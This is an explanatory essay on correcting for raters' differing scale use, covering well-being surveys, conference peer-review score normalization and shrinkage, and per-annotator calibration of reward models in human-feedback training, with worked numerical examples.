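How a person uses a rating scale is partly a general habit and partly specific to the kind of question. Benjamin and colleagues gave 701 people 388 calibration questions on 60 subjects. On average, about three-fifths of the variation in scale use on one subject was shared with the others. Among only the stories about personal or local matters, the share was about three-quarters. People may use the scale more consistently for such stories, or they may bring the same details from their own lives to all of them.

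### Which results change

Correcting for general scale use barely changed the coefficients in regressions of life satisfaction on personal characteristics, but it made more difference in the same regressions for freedom from anxiety. This is probably because answers about life satisfaction averaged near 70, where groups use the scale similarly, while answers about freedom from anxiety averaged near 55, where their use of it differs more. So whether a correction matters depends partly on where answers fall on the scale.

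Estimates of inequality in well-being changed the most. The variance fell by more than half for all four main well-being questions. But about four-fifths of this reduction came from removing response error (inconsistent or careless answers), and the rest from removing differences in scale use. Benjamin and colleagues couldn't measure response error in the well-being answers from the survey data, so they assumed it was the same as for the calibration questions. They think this probably understates it.

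They tested the method on height and weight, which can be measured physically. Respondents rated their height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. If the measures and the correction were perfect, regressing one on the other, with each in units of its own standard deviation, would give a coefficient of 1. The correction raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. Part of this rise occurs because the corrected calculation leaves out response error and so divides the ratings by a smaller standard deviation. If removing error halved the variance, this alone would raise 0.49 to 0.69. The correction may well have made people's ratings more comparable too, but by less than the rise in the coefficient suggests.

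Economists often correct for differences in scale use by comparing each person's answers only with their own earlier ones. This removes a constant shift, but only about half of the variance in shift lasted the seven weeks to the retest. The method also does not correct for stretch, and nearly 90 per cent of the variance in stretch persisted.

### Doubts about the anchors

The economists Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati reviewed the work for The Unjournal, an organization that publishes evaluations of research, and both rated it very highly. According to The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), Prati's main worry was that a large survey can rarely fit more than two or three calibration questions, and it is unclear how well the correction works with so few. Estimating both a shift and a stretch requires at least two. The authors replied briefly that they would look at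 how few questions are enough, and deferred a full response to a revised paper.

*Comments on Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Kaiser, 2026), slides for a March workshop, lists four assumptions. People's scales must be linear transformations of one another, they must perceive the calibration questions identically, they must use the scale the same way across questions, and their errors must be independent. Kaiser had found the evidence for linearity convincing. The second and third assumptions are harder to satisfy together. Everyone probably sees much the same circle, but people may not rate it the way they rate their lives. They are more likely to rate an imagined life that way, but less likely to all imagine the same life.

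The survey data fit this trade-off. People who gave higher average answers to the visual questions also tended to rate their own well-being higher, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the stories. The story ratings may capture more of the scale use that affects well-being ratings, or people's views of their own lives may influence how they rate the stories.

Kaiser suggests repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. If the results hardly change, people probably perceive the questions in the same way. He also asks whether the findings hold in other countries and in traditional survey panels, since the respondents were American online workers. He thinks the small change in the life-satisfaction regressions would be good news for the field if it held more widely.

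At the same workshop, Benjamin presented a revised analysis with about 10,000 people from the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel. The correction was no longer small. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) shows that with it, the coefficient of life satisfaction on log income rose 62 per cent, from 3.65 to 5.93. The unemployment coefficient went from −5.83 to −7.21, and the marriage coefficient hardly moved, from 5.21 to 5.47. The new correction used stories about life satisfaction itself, so the difference from the earlier result could come from the anchors as well as the sample.

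Changes like these matter to economists who use such regressions to put a price on things. If the logarithm is natural, the uncorrected coefficients imply that income would have to rise to about 4.9 times its level to make up for unemployment, and the corrected ones imply 3.4 times. Ori Heffetz, one of the authors, told the workshop that correction can change the price of unemployment by a factor of five. That figure must come from a different calculation, because the change here is much smaller. Such prices also depend on whether the steps on the scale are equal, which a linear correction can't establish. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers under different assumptions about the steps. The effects mostly kept their direction, but their relative sizes often changed.

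Benjamin also answered the objection that people fill gaps in the stories from their own lives. He argued that this doesn't invalidate the method unless they ignore the story completely. Whether he is right seems to depend on how they fill the gaps. Suppose everyone rates a story halfway between its level and the level of their own life. Rosa, whose own life is at 80, rates a story at level 40 as 60 and a story at level 60 as 70. She rates her own life 80, which is 20 points above her first answer, or twice the gap between her two answers. The stories are 20 points apart, so the method places her 40 points above the first one, at 80. Tom, whose own life is at 60, rates the stories 50 and 60 and his own life 60. The method places him 20 points above the first story, at 60, so it is correct for both of them.

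But in the earlier example, Rosa and Tom paid attention to the back pain and filled in only the money. A second story about worse pain would lower both of their answers by the same amount, and the correction would still remove the effect of money. So the defence works when people blend a story with their whole lives, but can fail when they supply one missing detail.

The new income result doesn't look like this kind of failure. The coefficient rose because people with higher incomes rated the stories lower. If they had filled in missing details from their own comfortable lives, they would have rated the stories higher, and the coefficient would have fallen. A different bias could still have inflated the coefficient. A modest life may look worse to someone used to a comfortable one. If richer people judge the stories by that harsher standard but not their own lives, the correction will exaggerate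 the effect of income.

Kaiser was still concerned about experiments. If a charity gives people money or therapy and their ratings rise, they may feel better or may have started to use the scale differently. Random assignment balances scale use between the groups at the start, but the treatment can still change it. "We know nothing about interventions," Kaiser told the workshop. He suggested adding calibration questions to the trials, which would show whether people who received help had also begun to rate the same stories and circles higher.

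## When does correcting ratings make them worse?

John Langford, a program chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tried correcting its review scores for each reviewer's habits. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes him: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." Langford's explanation was that each reviewer read only a few papers, and the quality of those papers varied much more than reviewers' tendencies did. A reviewer's average score then depends mostly on which papers they got, so subtracting it penalizes a paper whose reviewer also received good ones.

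### The break-even point

Correcting ratings can make them worse even when the organizers assign papers at random. Suppose reviewers' shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and one reviewer's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, which includes both noise and real differences between papers.

Without a correction, each rating contains an error from the reviewer's shift, with a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. To remove it, the organizers estimate the shift as the reviewer's average minus the overall average. After n ratings, this estimate has a sampling variance of 1/n. Subtracting it therefore replaces an error with a variance of 0.25 by one with a variance of 1/n, which is an improvement only if n is greater than 4. In general,

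break-even number of ratings = variance around the rater's own mean / variance of shifts.

These must be ratings of other papers, because a paper's own score can't show whether that score is too high. A reviewer must therefore have rated more than five papers in total before the correction helps.

The break-even point can be much higher at a real conference. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, whose program they had chaired. They fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores. Papers' objective quality, meaning the part of a score that reviewers share, had a variance of 1.28. Reviewers' shifts had a variance of 0.24, and their differing opinions of the same paper had a variance of 1.27. The break-even point is (1.28 + 1.27) / 0.24, or about 10.6 other papers, but reviewers averaged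 only about four papers each. For a reviewer with three other papers, subtracting the estimated shift would have replaced an error variance of 0.24 with 0.85. Even if the chairs had known every paper's objective quality, the differences of opinion would have put the break-even point at 5.3 papers per reviewer.

The possible gain was also small, because shifts made up only 9 per cent of the variance in scores. Removing them perfectly would have raised the share of variance that reflects objective quality from 46 to 50 per cent.

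The same correction can be safe when each reviewer rates more submissions. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) simulates grant review at the Swiss National Science Foundation, with 80 proposals per reviewer, and a computer science conference, with 5 papers per reviewer. If the NeurIPS variances applied to both, subtracting the estimated shift would cut the error variance from 0.24 to 0.03 at the foundation but raise it from 0.24 to 0.64 at the conference.

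Larger shifts also lower the break-even point. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), people rated reviews instead of papers. The variance of shifts was about 0.45 times the variance of quality for most types of evaluator and 0.78 times for authors, compared with 0.19 for the NeurIPS papers. If other disagreements were as large, relative to quality, as they were at NeurIPS, the break-even point would be between four and five ratings for most types of evaluator and under three for authors.

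### Standardizing a handful of scores

Dividing by a reviewer's spread can do further damage. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulates a conference with three papers per reviewer. One correction it considers is to standardize each reviewer's three scores. The highest score then always falls between 0.58 and 1.15, unless all three are equal, so a reviewer's favourite paper gets much the same score whether it is the best at the conference or only the best of three weak ones.

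Adding raters doesn't necessarily fix the errors that a correction introduces. For example, 1,000 items might have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. Each rater scores item 1, item 2 and one other item, and everyone reports the true quality. If an analyst rescales each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, items 3 through 1,000 all get a 1, however many people rate them. The correction has removed nearly all the information in the raw scores.

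Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in *Robust Sparse Voting* to prove that a broad class of methods can fail to recover the true scores, even when all raters agree about the items and differ only in how they shift and stretch the scale. These methods normalize each rater's scores separately, for instance with z-scores, and then combine the scores for each item. Comparing the raters on items 1 and 2, which they all scored, would avoid the problem.

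### Subtracting part of the shift

The organizers can also subtract only a fraction w of the estimated shift. The part of the true shift that remains then has a variance of (1 − w)² × V(shift), and the correction adds noise with a variance of w² × V(sampling). The total is smallest when

w = V(shift) / [V(shift) + V(sampling)].

This is shrinkage, which moves the correction towards zero, the average shift, and moves it further when there are few ratings. In the example with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, V(shift) is 0.25 and V(sampling) is 1/n for n ratings.

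| Other ratings | Fraction subtracted | Error variance, no correction | Error variance, full correction | Error variance, shrinkage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.028 | 0.025 |

If the variances are right, shrinkage does better than both alternatives for any number of ratings. It helps most when ratings are scarce, and after 36 ratings the full correction is almost as good. The variances come from the whole pool of raters, so an analyst can estimate them well even if each person has rated very little. An analyst can use the same formula for people who label only a few outputs to train an AI model.

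NeurIPS used a correction of this kind. According to the blog post *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), John Platt built the first version in 2002 as an area chair, overseeing the reviews for a group of papers. The 2014 version estimated papers' quality and reviewers' shifts together, with shrinkage. Using only a reviewer's own four scores, it would have subtracted about 27 per cent of the apparent shift. Area chairs saw the corrected scores beside the raw ones, so they could disregard a correction that looked wrong.

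Shrinkage reduces errors caused by chance, but not those caused by systematic differences in which essays each rater reads. If Ben always reads the shortlist, w still approaches 1 as he rates more essays, and the correction removes more of the shortlisted essays' real advantage.

Tests of rater corrections have had mixed results. *Peer-review under review* (2018) rescaled the grades from 1,223 referee sessions for telescope proposals at the European Southern Observatory to the same mean and standard deviation. This aligned the referees' scales but didn't change the proposals' ranks dramatically, especially near the top and bottom. *Scaling Success* (2025), a review of peer-grading research, reports a much larger effect in a system called LearnEval, where calibration raised the correlation between students' and instructors' grades from 0.19 to 0.72.

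Standardizing also made rankings of translation systems more repeatable in simulations by Riley and colleagues, though often only modestly. Their 13 translators had supplied nearly 140,000 ratings in total, far too many for Langford's problem to arise. But a more repeatable ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, and Riley and colleagues warn that reducing a ranking's variance could also bias it.

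### Base rates of rare signals

Having few ratings is an even bigger problem when an analyst wants to know how often someone uses a rare word. A reviewer who calls 2 per cent of essays "excellent" has a 36 per cent chance of never using the word in 50 essays. Estimating that 2 per cent rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 800 ratings.

A system that weights signals by surprisal can go badly wrong when a reviewer has given few ratings. If the reviewer has never said "excellent", the observed base rate is 0 and their first "excellent" has infinite surprisal. If their only rating so far is "excellent", the observed base rate is 100 per cent and the system will give the next "excellent" no weight.

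Shrinkage fixes both cases. Suppose base rates for "excellent" average 10 per cent across reviewers, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The variance of base rates is then 0.06² = 0.0036. A single yes-or-no rating varies around its own reviewer's base rate with an average variance of 0.10 × 0.90 − 0.0036 = 0.0864. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a break-even point of 24 ratings, and the shrinkage formula becomes

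estimated base rate = (number of "excellent" ratings + 2.4) / (number of ratings + 24).

This amounts to adding 24 imaginary ratings to everyone's record, 10 per cent of them "excellent".

| Record | Observed base rate | Surprisal | Shrunken base rate | Surprisal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 of 12 | 0% | infinite | 6.7% | 3.9 bits |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 13.6% | 2.9 bits |
| 2 of 100 | 2% | 5.6 bits | 3.5% | 4.8 bits |
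| 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 5.6 bits | 2.2% | 5.5 bits |

Shrinking raters' estimated base rates towards the average makes the estimates less accurate for raters who really are unusual. If Ana's true base rate for "excellent" is 2 per cent, the system will overestimate how often she uses the word for her first few hundred essays. Choosing a more suitable group to average over reduces this error. For example, if experienced reviewers use the word less often than new ones, the system can shrink each reviewer's rate towards the average for their own group.

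### When the distortion isn't a shift or a stretch

A correction can also fail, even with plenty of data, if it assumes the wrong kind of distortion. Suppose Ana's scores match the essays' true quality. Ben's scores separate weak essays clearly but squeeze the good ones together near the top. An analyst converts Ben's scores to Ana's scale by matching the two raters' means and standard deviations on four essays they both scored.

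| True quality and Ana's score | Ben's score | Ben's score after conversion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 7.3 |

Now Ana alone reads an essay of quality 7.5 and gives it 7.5. Ben's raw 9 for the best essay correctly ranked it above Ana's, but the conversion lowers his score to 7.3, which wrongly ranks it below. The conversion also fixes the opposite mistake, because Ben's raw 8 for the essay of quality 6 had ranked it above Ana's too. Whether the conversion helps overall depends on which comparisons matter most. An editor awarding a single prize would do better with the raw scores here.

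Peer-review researchers have since developed more flexible corrections. Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021) note in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* that earlier methods usually assumed that reviewers distort scores in simple ways, such as linearly, or used only the order of the scores. Their method can handle different types of distortion, depending on what the organizers know in advance. On synthetic data, it consistently selected top papers better than averaging the scores did. But a flexible correction has more to estimate, so it needs either more ratings or reliable prior knowledge.

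A model can also be wrong about how independent the ratings are. At NeurIPS in 2014, two committees separately reviewed 166 of the papers, and their average corrected scores had a correlation of 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence's model implies about 0.75 for committees of three reviewers each. They consider 0.55 consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, which is the correlation the model implies between two individual reviewers. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influenced one another through discussion, which would make the model overestimate how much of a score reflects the paper's objective quality.

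### Keeping only the rankings

An analyst who doesn't trust any model of scale use can keep only each rater's ordering of the items. That order stays the same however a rater distorts the scale, as long as the rater gives better items higher scores. *Scaling Success* suggests replacing scores with rankings in peer grading, and cites a study in which students' scores varied considerably but the order of the submissions stayed consistent.

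Rankings discard useful information too. A reviewer assigned three superb papers and one assigned three poor papers both report a best, a middle and a worst. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) uses rankings alongside scores. In its model, the rankings can make estimates more accurate when reviewers are biased, but when reviewers are unbiased, a plain average of their scores is the most accurate estimate possible.

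Wang and Shah proved that something can be learned from the scores even when each reviewer reads only one item, so that there are no rankings. Their proof assumes nothing about how reviewers distort scores, except that they give better items higher scores.

Their simplest case has two items and two reviewers, each of whom scores one item chosen at random. An estimator limited to rankings has to guess, so it is right 50 per cent of the time. Wang and Shah instead choose the item with the higher score with probability

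[1 + w(gap)] / 2,

where the gap is the absolute difference between the two scores, and w can be any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One example is w(gap) = gap / (1 + gap). The larger the gap, the more often the rule trusts the higher score.

Suppose Ana would give the better essay a 4 and the worse one a 3, while Ben would give them a 9 and a 7.

| Who reads the better essay | Score of better essay | Score of worse essay | Gap | Chance of choosing correctly |
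|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 4 | 7 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Ben | 9 | 3 | 6 | 92.9% |

The worse essay gets the higher score when Ana reads the better one, but the better essay gets it when Ben does. The gap between the scores is larger in Ben's case, so the rule gives it more weight and chooses correctly 52.7 per cent of the time on average.

This isn't a lucky choice of numbers. Add the better essay's lead over the worse one under the two assignments, counting it as negative when the better essay scores lower:

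[Ana(better) − Ben(worse)] + [Ben(better) − Ana(worse)] = [Ana(better) − Ana(worse)] + [Ben(better) − Ben(worse)].

Both brackets on the right are positive, because each reviewer gives the better essay a higher score than the worse one. So the leads on the left add up to more than 0. If one lead is negative, the other must be positive and larger in magnitude.

No rule without randomness can guarantee the same. Always choosing the higher score is right only half the time in this example. A rule that chose the higher score when the gap exceeded 5, and the lower score otherwise, would be right every time here. But it would always be wrong for two reviewers who would both give the better essay an 8 and the worse one a 7.

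Wang and Shah extend the method to comparisons with many raters and to ranking many items. When two items have different raters, comparing their mean or median scores is not guaranteed to beat guessing, even with thousands of raters. For example, if one rater's scores are high enough to outweigh everyone else's, whichever item that rater gets will have the higher mean.

The guarantee is weak in practice because the success rate only has to be above 50 per cent, by however small an amount. If Ben's scores ran 1,000 points above Ana's and each of them scored the two essays 1 point apart, the rule would be right 50.00005 per cent of the time. In a simulation with true qualities between 0 and 1 and one reviewer who added 1 to every score, the rule made about 9 per cent fewer errors than guessing, so it was right about 54.5 per cent of the time. When neither reviewer distorted the scores, it was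 right just over 60 per cent of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. The proof refutes the claim that only the rankings matter, but an organizer who knows even roughly how reviewers use the scale can usually do better than the rule.

*Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) needs no record of a reviewer's past scores. Each reviewer votes to accept or reject a paper and predicts how another reviewer will vote. The paper's score is its share of "accept" votes minus the share expected from the predictions, divided by a measure of how strongly reviewers' votes are correlated. If two papers each get two "accept" votes out of three and the correlation is the same, the one whose reviewers expected less support scores higher. This method avoids estimating each reviewer's personal shift from three or four papers, but it relies on reviewers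 predicting one another's votes sensibly.

### When habits change

A correction also becomes less accurate as raters change. Suppose Ben rated 1 point too generously last year, learned of it and is now neutral. If we still subtract 1 point from his ratings, they will be 1 point too low.

Suppose raters' shifts have variance V in each year and correlation ρ between the two years. Even if we know last year's shifts exactly, subtracting them from this year's ratings leaves an error variance of 2V(1 − ρ). This is less than V, the error variance without correction, only if ρ is greater than 0.5. The best fraction to subtract is ρ, which leaves V(1 − ρ²).

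In the well-being surveys by Benjamin and colleagues, respondents' shifts measured seven weeks apart had a correlation (ρ) of about 0.5. At that correlation, subtracting a respondent's whole earlier shift would not reduce the error variance, while subtracting half of it would remove a quarter. For AI judges, a correction can become useless as soon as the model version changes.

Using only recent ratings reduces the error from changes in a rater's habits, but leaves fewer ratings to estimate the shift. If those habits change faster than ratings accumulate, a full correction may not help, whatever window is used.

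Whole groups of raters can drift as well. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, and estimated the average score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance. This score fell by between 0.33 and 1.09 points in each of the 14 research areas with three years of data, while submissions grew from 7,237 to 18,790. The reviewers, the papers and the decision policy may all have changed, and the data can't show how much any individual reviewer drifted. But anyone who judged the latest scores by the older standard would have underestimated a paper's chances.

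The study suggests that an automatic correction could also do harm by repeating allowances that area chairs may already make for strict reviewers in certain fields. Among papers that scored about 5 in 2026, acceptance rates typically differed by about 6 percentage points between two topics, and these allowances may explain some of the difference.

### When the difference is the message

Even a precise, up-to-date correction can remove information that the ratings should convey, such as how strongly each person prefers an option. Suppose Ana and Ben rate two venues for a meeting out of 10. Ana gives the first a 6 and the second a 5. Ben uses a wheelchair and the first venue has steps, so he gives it a 1 and the second a 9. The second venue's raw total is 7 points higher. If an organizer standardizes each person's two scores, Ana's mild preference counts as much as Ben's strong one and the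 venues tie.

Philosophers and economists have long debated a version of this problem. A person's choices can show how strong one of their preferences is compared with their others, but not compared with someone else's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers ways to put different people's preferences, or competing moral theories, on a common scale. It tentatively favours giving each person or theory the same variance, on the principle that each should have "equal say".

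In the geometric form of the argument, a rater's scores for n items are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A rater who gives every item the same score has no influence on which item wins. The distance from a rater's point to the nearest point with all scores equal is proportional to the standard deviation of the rater's scores. So if this distance measures influence, raters have equal influence exactly when their scores have equal standard deviations.

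Other measures of distance lead to other rules. One rule gives every rater the same range, but this favours people who sort everything into two groups. Suppose one rater gives half the items a 0 and the other half a 10, while another scores nearly everything close to 5 and very rarely uses 0 or 10. Both have a range of 10, but the first has far more influence over an ordinary choice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online account of related work, says the search for a principled normalization "in a certain sense" failed, because it produced no clear winner.

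Giving raters equal influence is appealing because widely spread scores may only reflect a habit of using extreme numbers. Even if the scores reflect real feelings, without it one person with extremely strong preferences, whom philosophers call a "utility monster", could decide everything for the group. Riley and colleagues tried giving extra weight to translators who mark more errors, in case they are more thorough, but this had little benefit when the researchers assigned translations at random.

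The argument against correction is that some people really do have more at stake. *Statistical normalization methods* acknowledges this objection for moral theories. We can't be unfair to a theory as we can to a person, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should presumably represent it that way. Its authors disagree about whether "equal say" has any bearing on how theories compare. The book *Moral Uncertainty* recommends equal variance only for theories whose strengths can't be compared, and presents it as a way to reach a decision rather than a discovery about those strengths. By the same reasoning, an organizer who knows about the steps should treat Ben's preference as stronger than Ana's.

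How much the correction shrinks Ben's preference also depends on which of his scores the organizer uses to measure his spread. The article favors equalizing variance across all the decisions someone might face, so that some can matter more to them than others. The book tentatively favors equalizing it within each decision, partly because people can rarely survey every possible option. A long record of ratings makes the first approach practical. If Ana's and Ben's past scores both have a standard deviation of 2, dividing their scores by 2 leaves Ben's preference between the venues eight times as strong as Ana's.

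That still understates the feelings of someone who cares more than other people about nearly everything, because their ratings look just like those of someone who habitually uses extreme numbers. Telling the two apart requires anchors, such as the dark circles in the well-being surveys.

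## Does correcting for each annotator help when AI models learn from human feedback?

Developers who train a reward model usually ask annotators to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt instead of scoring each one. This format removes some differences between annotators, so correcting for each annotator can only help with the differences that remain.

### What a choice cancels

Most reward models learn from choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

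P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

The log-odds of choosing A are therefore r(A) − r(B), much as the log-odds of a right answer in the Rasch model are ability minus difficulty. If A's reward is 1 higher, annotators choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 3 higher, 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains a language model to write answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

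Suppose Ben is 2 points more generous than Ana about everything. His generosity raises both answers equally:

[r(A) + 2] − [r(B) + 2] = r(A) − r(B)

So he chooses A exactly as often as she does. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that choices can identify only differences in reward.

This also means that choices don't fix the level of the rewards. A developer could add 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt without changing any predicted choice, so comparing rewards across prompts is risky. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried to find difficult prompts by picking those whose answers had low average rewards. But long conversations got lower rewards whether or not they were difficult, so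 this method picked far too many role-play and romantic prompts. The researchers switched to prompts whose answers varied most in reward, a measure that doesn't depend on the level.

Some rater biases remain when raters choose between two answers, because they favour one position instead of affecting both answers equally. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), workers who saw one answer at a time also compared it with the previous one. They preferred the current answer 70 per cent of the time. Showing answers in random order balances this preference over many choices, but the preference still adds noise to each choice.

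### Consistent and inconsistent annotators

A choice also leaves differences in how reliably annotators pick the better answer. A common version of the model gives each annotator j a consistency parameter β(j), which AI researchers often call rationality:

P(j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(j) × [r(A) − r(B)])).

Suppose β is 2 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, and the better answer's reward is always 1 higher. If people like Ana label one set of pairs and people like Ben label another, a model that ignores β will estimate the gap as 2 in the first set and 0.5 in the second. It ranks the answers correctly in both sets but makes one gap four times as large as the other.

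Estimating β can correct this if the two groups judge some of the same pairs, just as shared essays must link reviewers. The developer must also choose a unit, for example by setting the average β to 1, because doubling every β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

As in the testing models, the information in a choice grows with the square of the annotator's consistency. When two answers are nearly equal, Ana's choice between them gives 16 times as much information about their rewards as Ben's. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use this relationship to decide which annotator should label which pair.

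A single β per annotator is often too simple. A programmer may judge code well and medical advice badly, so some methods in the survey let β vary with the type of prompt, and others with the annotator's background. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats bias as dependent on the individual response. For example, an annotator might judge most answers carefully but rate confident ones too highly.

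*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, as Dawid and Skene did for medical observers, and uses these estimates to weight the preferences in training. The method assumes that each pair of responses has a correct preference, which is reasonable only for some questions.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Many developers also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is, so differences in how raters use the scale matter again. Suppose Ana says "much better" only when she sees a gap of more than 2, while Ben says it for any gap above 0.5. If both see a gap of 1 between two answers, Ana reports "slightly better" and Ben reports "much better". If the developer trains the reward model to leave a gap of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the gap it learns will depend on who rated the pair.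 Ben's general generosity still cancels out because it raises both answers equally, but his threshold for "much better" still affects the result.

Using scores reintroduces even more of the differences in how raters use the scale. If one person scores both answers and the developer uses the difference between the scores, that person's shift (their tendency to score high or low) cancels, but their stretch (how widely they spread their scores) remains. If the reward model learns to predict each score separately, both remain.

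In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, a model that used an answer's text and the worker's mouse and eye movements explained only about 5 per cent of the variance in scores from 1 to 5. The paper suggests that some workers may lean towards high scores and others towards low ones. But workers rarely changed their score during a session, and correcting their scores cannot recover judgements they never expressed.

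### Predicting each person's scores

Raj tested corrections for shift and stretch with PEBS, a method that leaves the reward model itself unchanged. The main test used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries talked with various AI models and scored their answers from 0 to 100. Raj first trained one reward model on everybody's choices, then fitted a line for each person:

score = shift + stretch × reward + error.

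Finally, PEBS moves each person's shift and stretch towards the average, using the shrinkage formula from the previous section. It adjusts the two separately because they were almost uncorrelated across people.

Raj fitted these lines for 1,394 participants with at least six scores each, and checked the predictions on scores left out of the fitting.

| Calibration | Typical error (points) | Reduction in error |
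|---|---:|---:|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | |
| A line for each person, no shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| A line for each person, with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | 8.58% |

The gain is statistically reliable but is only about 2 points out of 100, and most of the error remains. The gain fell to 7.55 per cent when Raj predicted people's later scores from their earlier ones, and to 5.88 per cent when the test left out whole conversations. In that test, a competing method that sorts users into learned types had a gain of 8.13 per cent.

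Demographic traits such as age, education and political orientation couldn't replace the personal lines. Only gender had a statistically clear relationship with shift, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variance.

Shrinkage mattered most for people with few scores. Without it, personal lines needed about 20 scores per person to match the common line, whereas PEBS did better than the common line from five scores up. Raj estimates a standard deviation of about 10.8 points for the shifts and 23.5 for the remaining error. By the break-even rule in the previous section, subtracting a shift alone would start to reduce error after 23.5² / 10.8², or about 4.7, scores per person. The unshrunk lines therefore probably needed most of their extra scores to estimate the stretch.

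With about three scores per person, PEBS did worse than the common line, although in theory shrinkage should never hurt on average. This may be because the method has to use those same few scores to estimate how much to shrink. Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given five scores.

### Where the gain comes from

Most of the improvement comes from knowing each person's usual score. Correcting only the shift reduced the error by 7.46 per cent, and correcting only the stretch reduced it by 0.74 per cent. Raj also scrambled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers, and the gain from the shift remained. If Ben usually gives scores around 80, predicting 80 for his next one works fairly well even with a useless reward model. Only the gain from the stretch, about one percentage point, depends on informative rewards.

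The results were different on PluriHarms, the harm ratings discussed earlier. Correcting only the shift or only the stretch made predictions worse, but correcting both reduced the error by 9.66 per cent. This is hard to explain, because knowing a person's usual score should help there too.

The stretch also reflects an annotator's tastes, not only how they use numbers. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between scores and rewards, multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores and divided by that of the rewards. Suppose Ana's and Ben's scores both have a standard deviation of 20 and the rewards have one of 2. If Ana's scores correlate with the rewards at 0.8 and Ben's at 0.2, her stretch is 8 and his is 2. Ben uses as much of the scale as Ana does, but his tastes differ from those of the crowd that trained the reward model. Raj attributes most of the variation in stretch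 on PRISM to differences in values.

PEBS can't improve predictions of which answer a person will choose, because any line with a positive stretch keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose two answers have rewards of 2 and 1. Ana's line, 40 + 5 × reward, predicts scores of 50 and 45, and Ben's, 50 + 20 × reward, predicts 90 and 70. The order doesn't change, so the accuracy on pairs was 0.6834 with both the common line and PEBS. One of the 1,394 people had a slightly negative stretch after shrinkage, but this didn't affect the result.

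On average, PEBS improved a measure of how confident the reward model should be about each choice by 5.7 per cent. The typical pair hardly changed, and Raj attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual shifts. This explanation is puzzling if the measure uses the standard Bradley-Terry formula, where a shift cancels out and only a stretch matters.

The method barely reduced error on graded choices. On MultiPref, a dataset that uses a five-point preference scale, Raj's formula predicted an 18 per cent reduction in error, but error fell by only 0.47 per cent. Raj attributes the gap to the assumption that ratings follow normal curves. Personal thresholds, like those in the testing and recommender models, seem a more natural correction for labels such as "slightly better".

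Correcting for each annotator before training might help more, because a reward model trained on raw scores also learns the errors that pooling causes. PEBS starts from a finished reward model, so it leaves those errors in place.

### Failures with flat rewards

In one test, Raj treated each of the five scoring dimensions in the HelpSteer2 dataset, such as coherence and verbosity, as a rater, because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. PEBS seems to fail for certain AI models when dimensions stand in for human raters. With models trained to score coherence, PEBS increased the error on coherence by 171 per cent for Llama-3-8B and by 110 per cent for Yi-1.5-34B. For Mistral-Small-22B, the third model in what Raj calls the Llama family, the error fell by 20 per cent, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect.

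After training on verbosity instead, PEBS reduced the coherence error by over 40 per cent for all three models but made their verbosity predictions worse.

In the two clear failures, the model gave nearly the same coherence score to everything. The standard error of a stretch is the noise divided by both the spread of the rewards and the square root of the number of ratings, so it becomes very large when the rewards hardly vary. Raj presents the nearly uniform scores as a warning sign, not a proven cause of the failures.

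With real raters, PEBS reduced the error in all six combinations of two datasets and three reward models, one of which was a small Llama model. Developers therefore don't need to avoid Llama models, but they should check that the rewards vary before fitting a line for each rater.

### Does the trained model improve?

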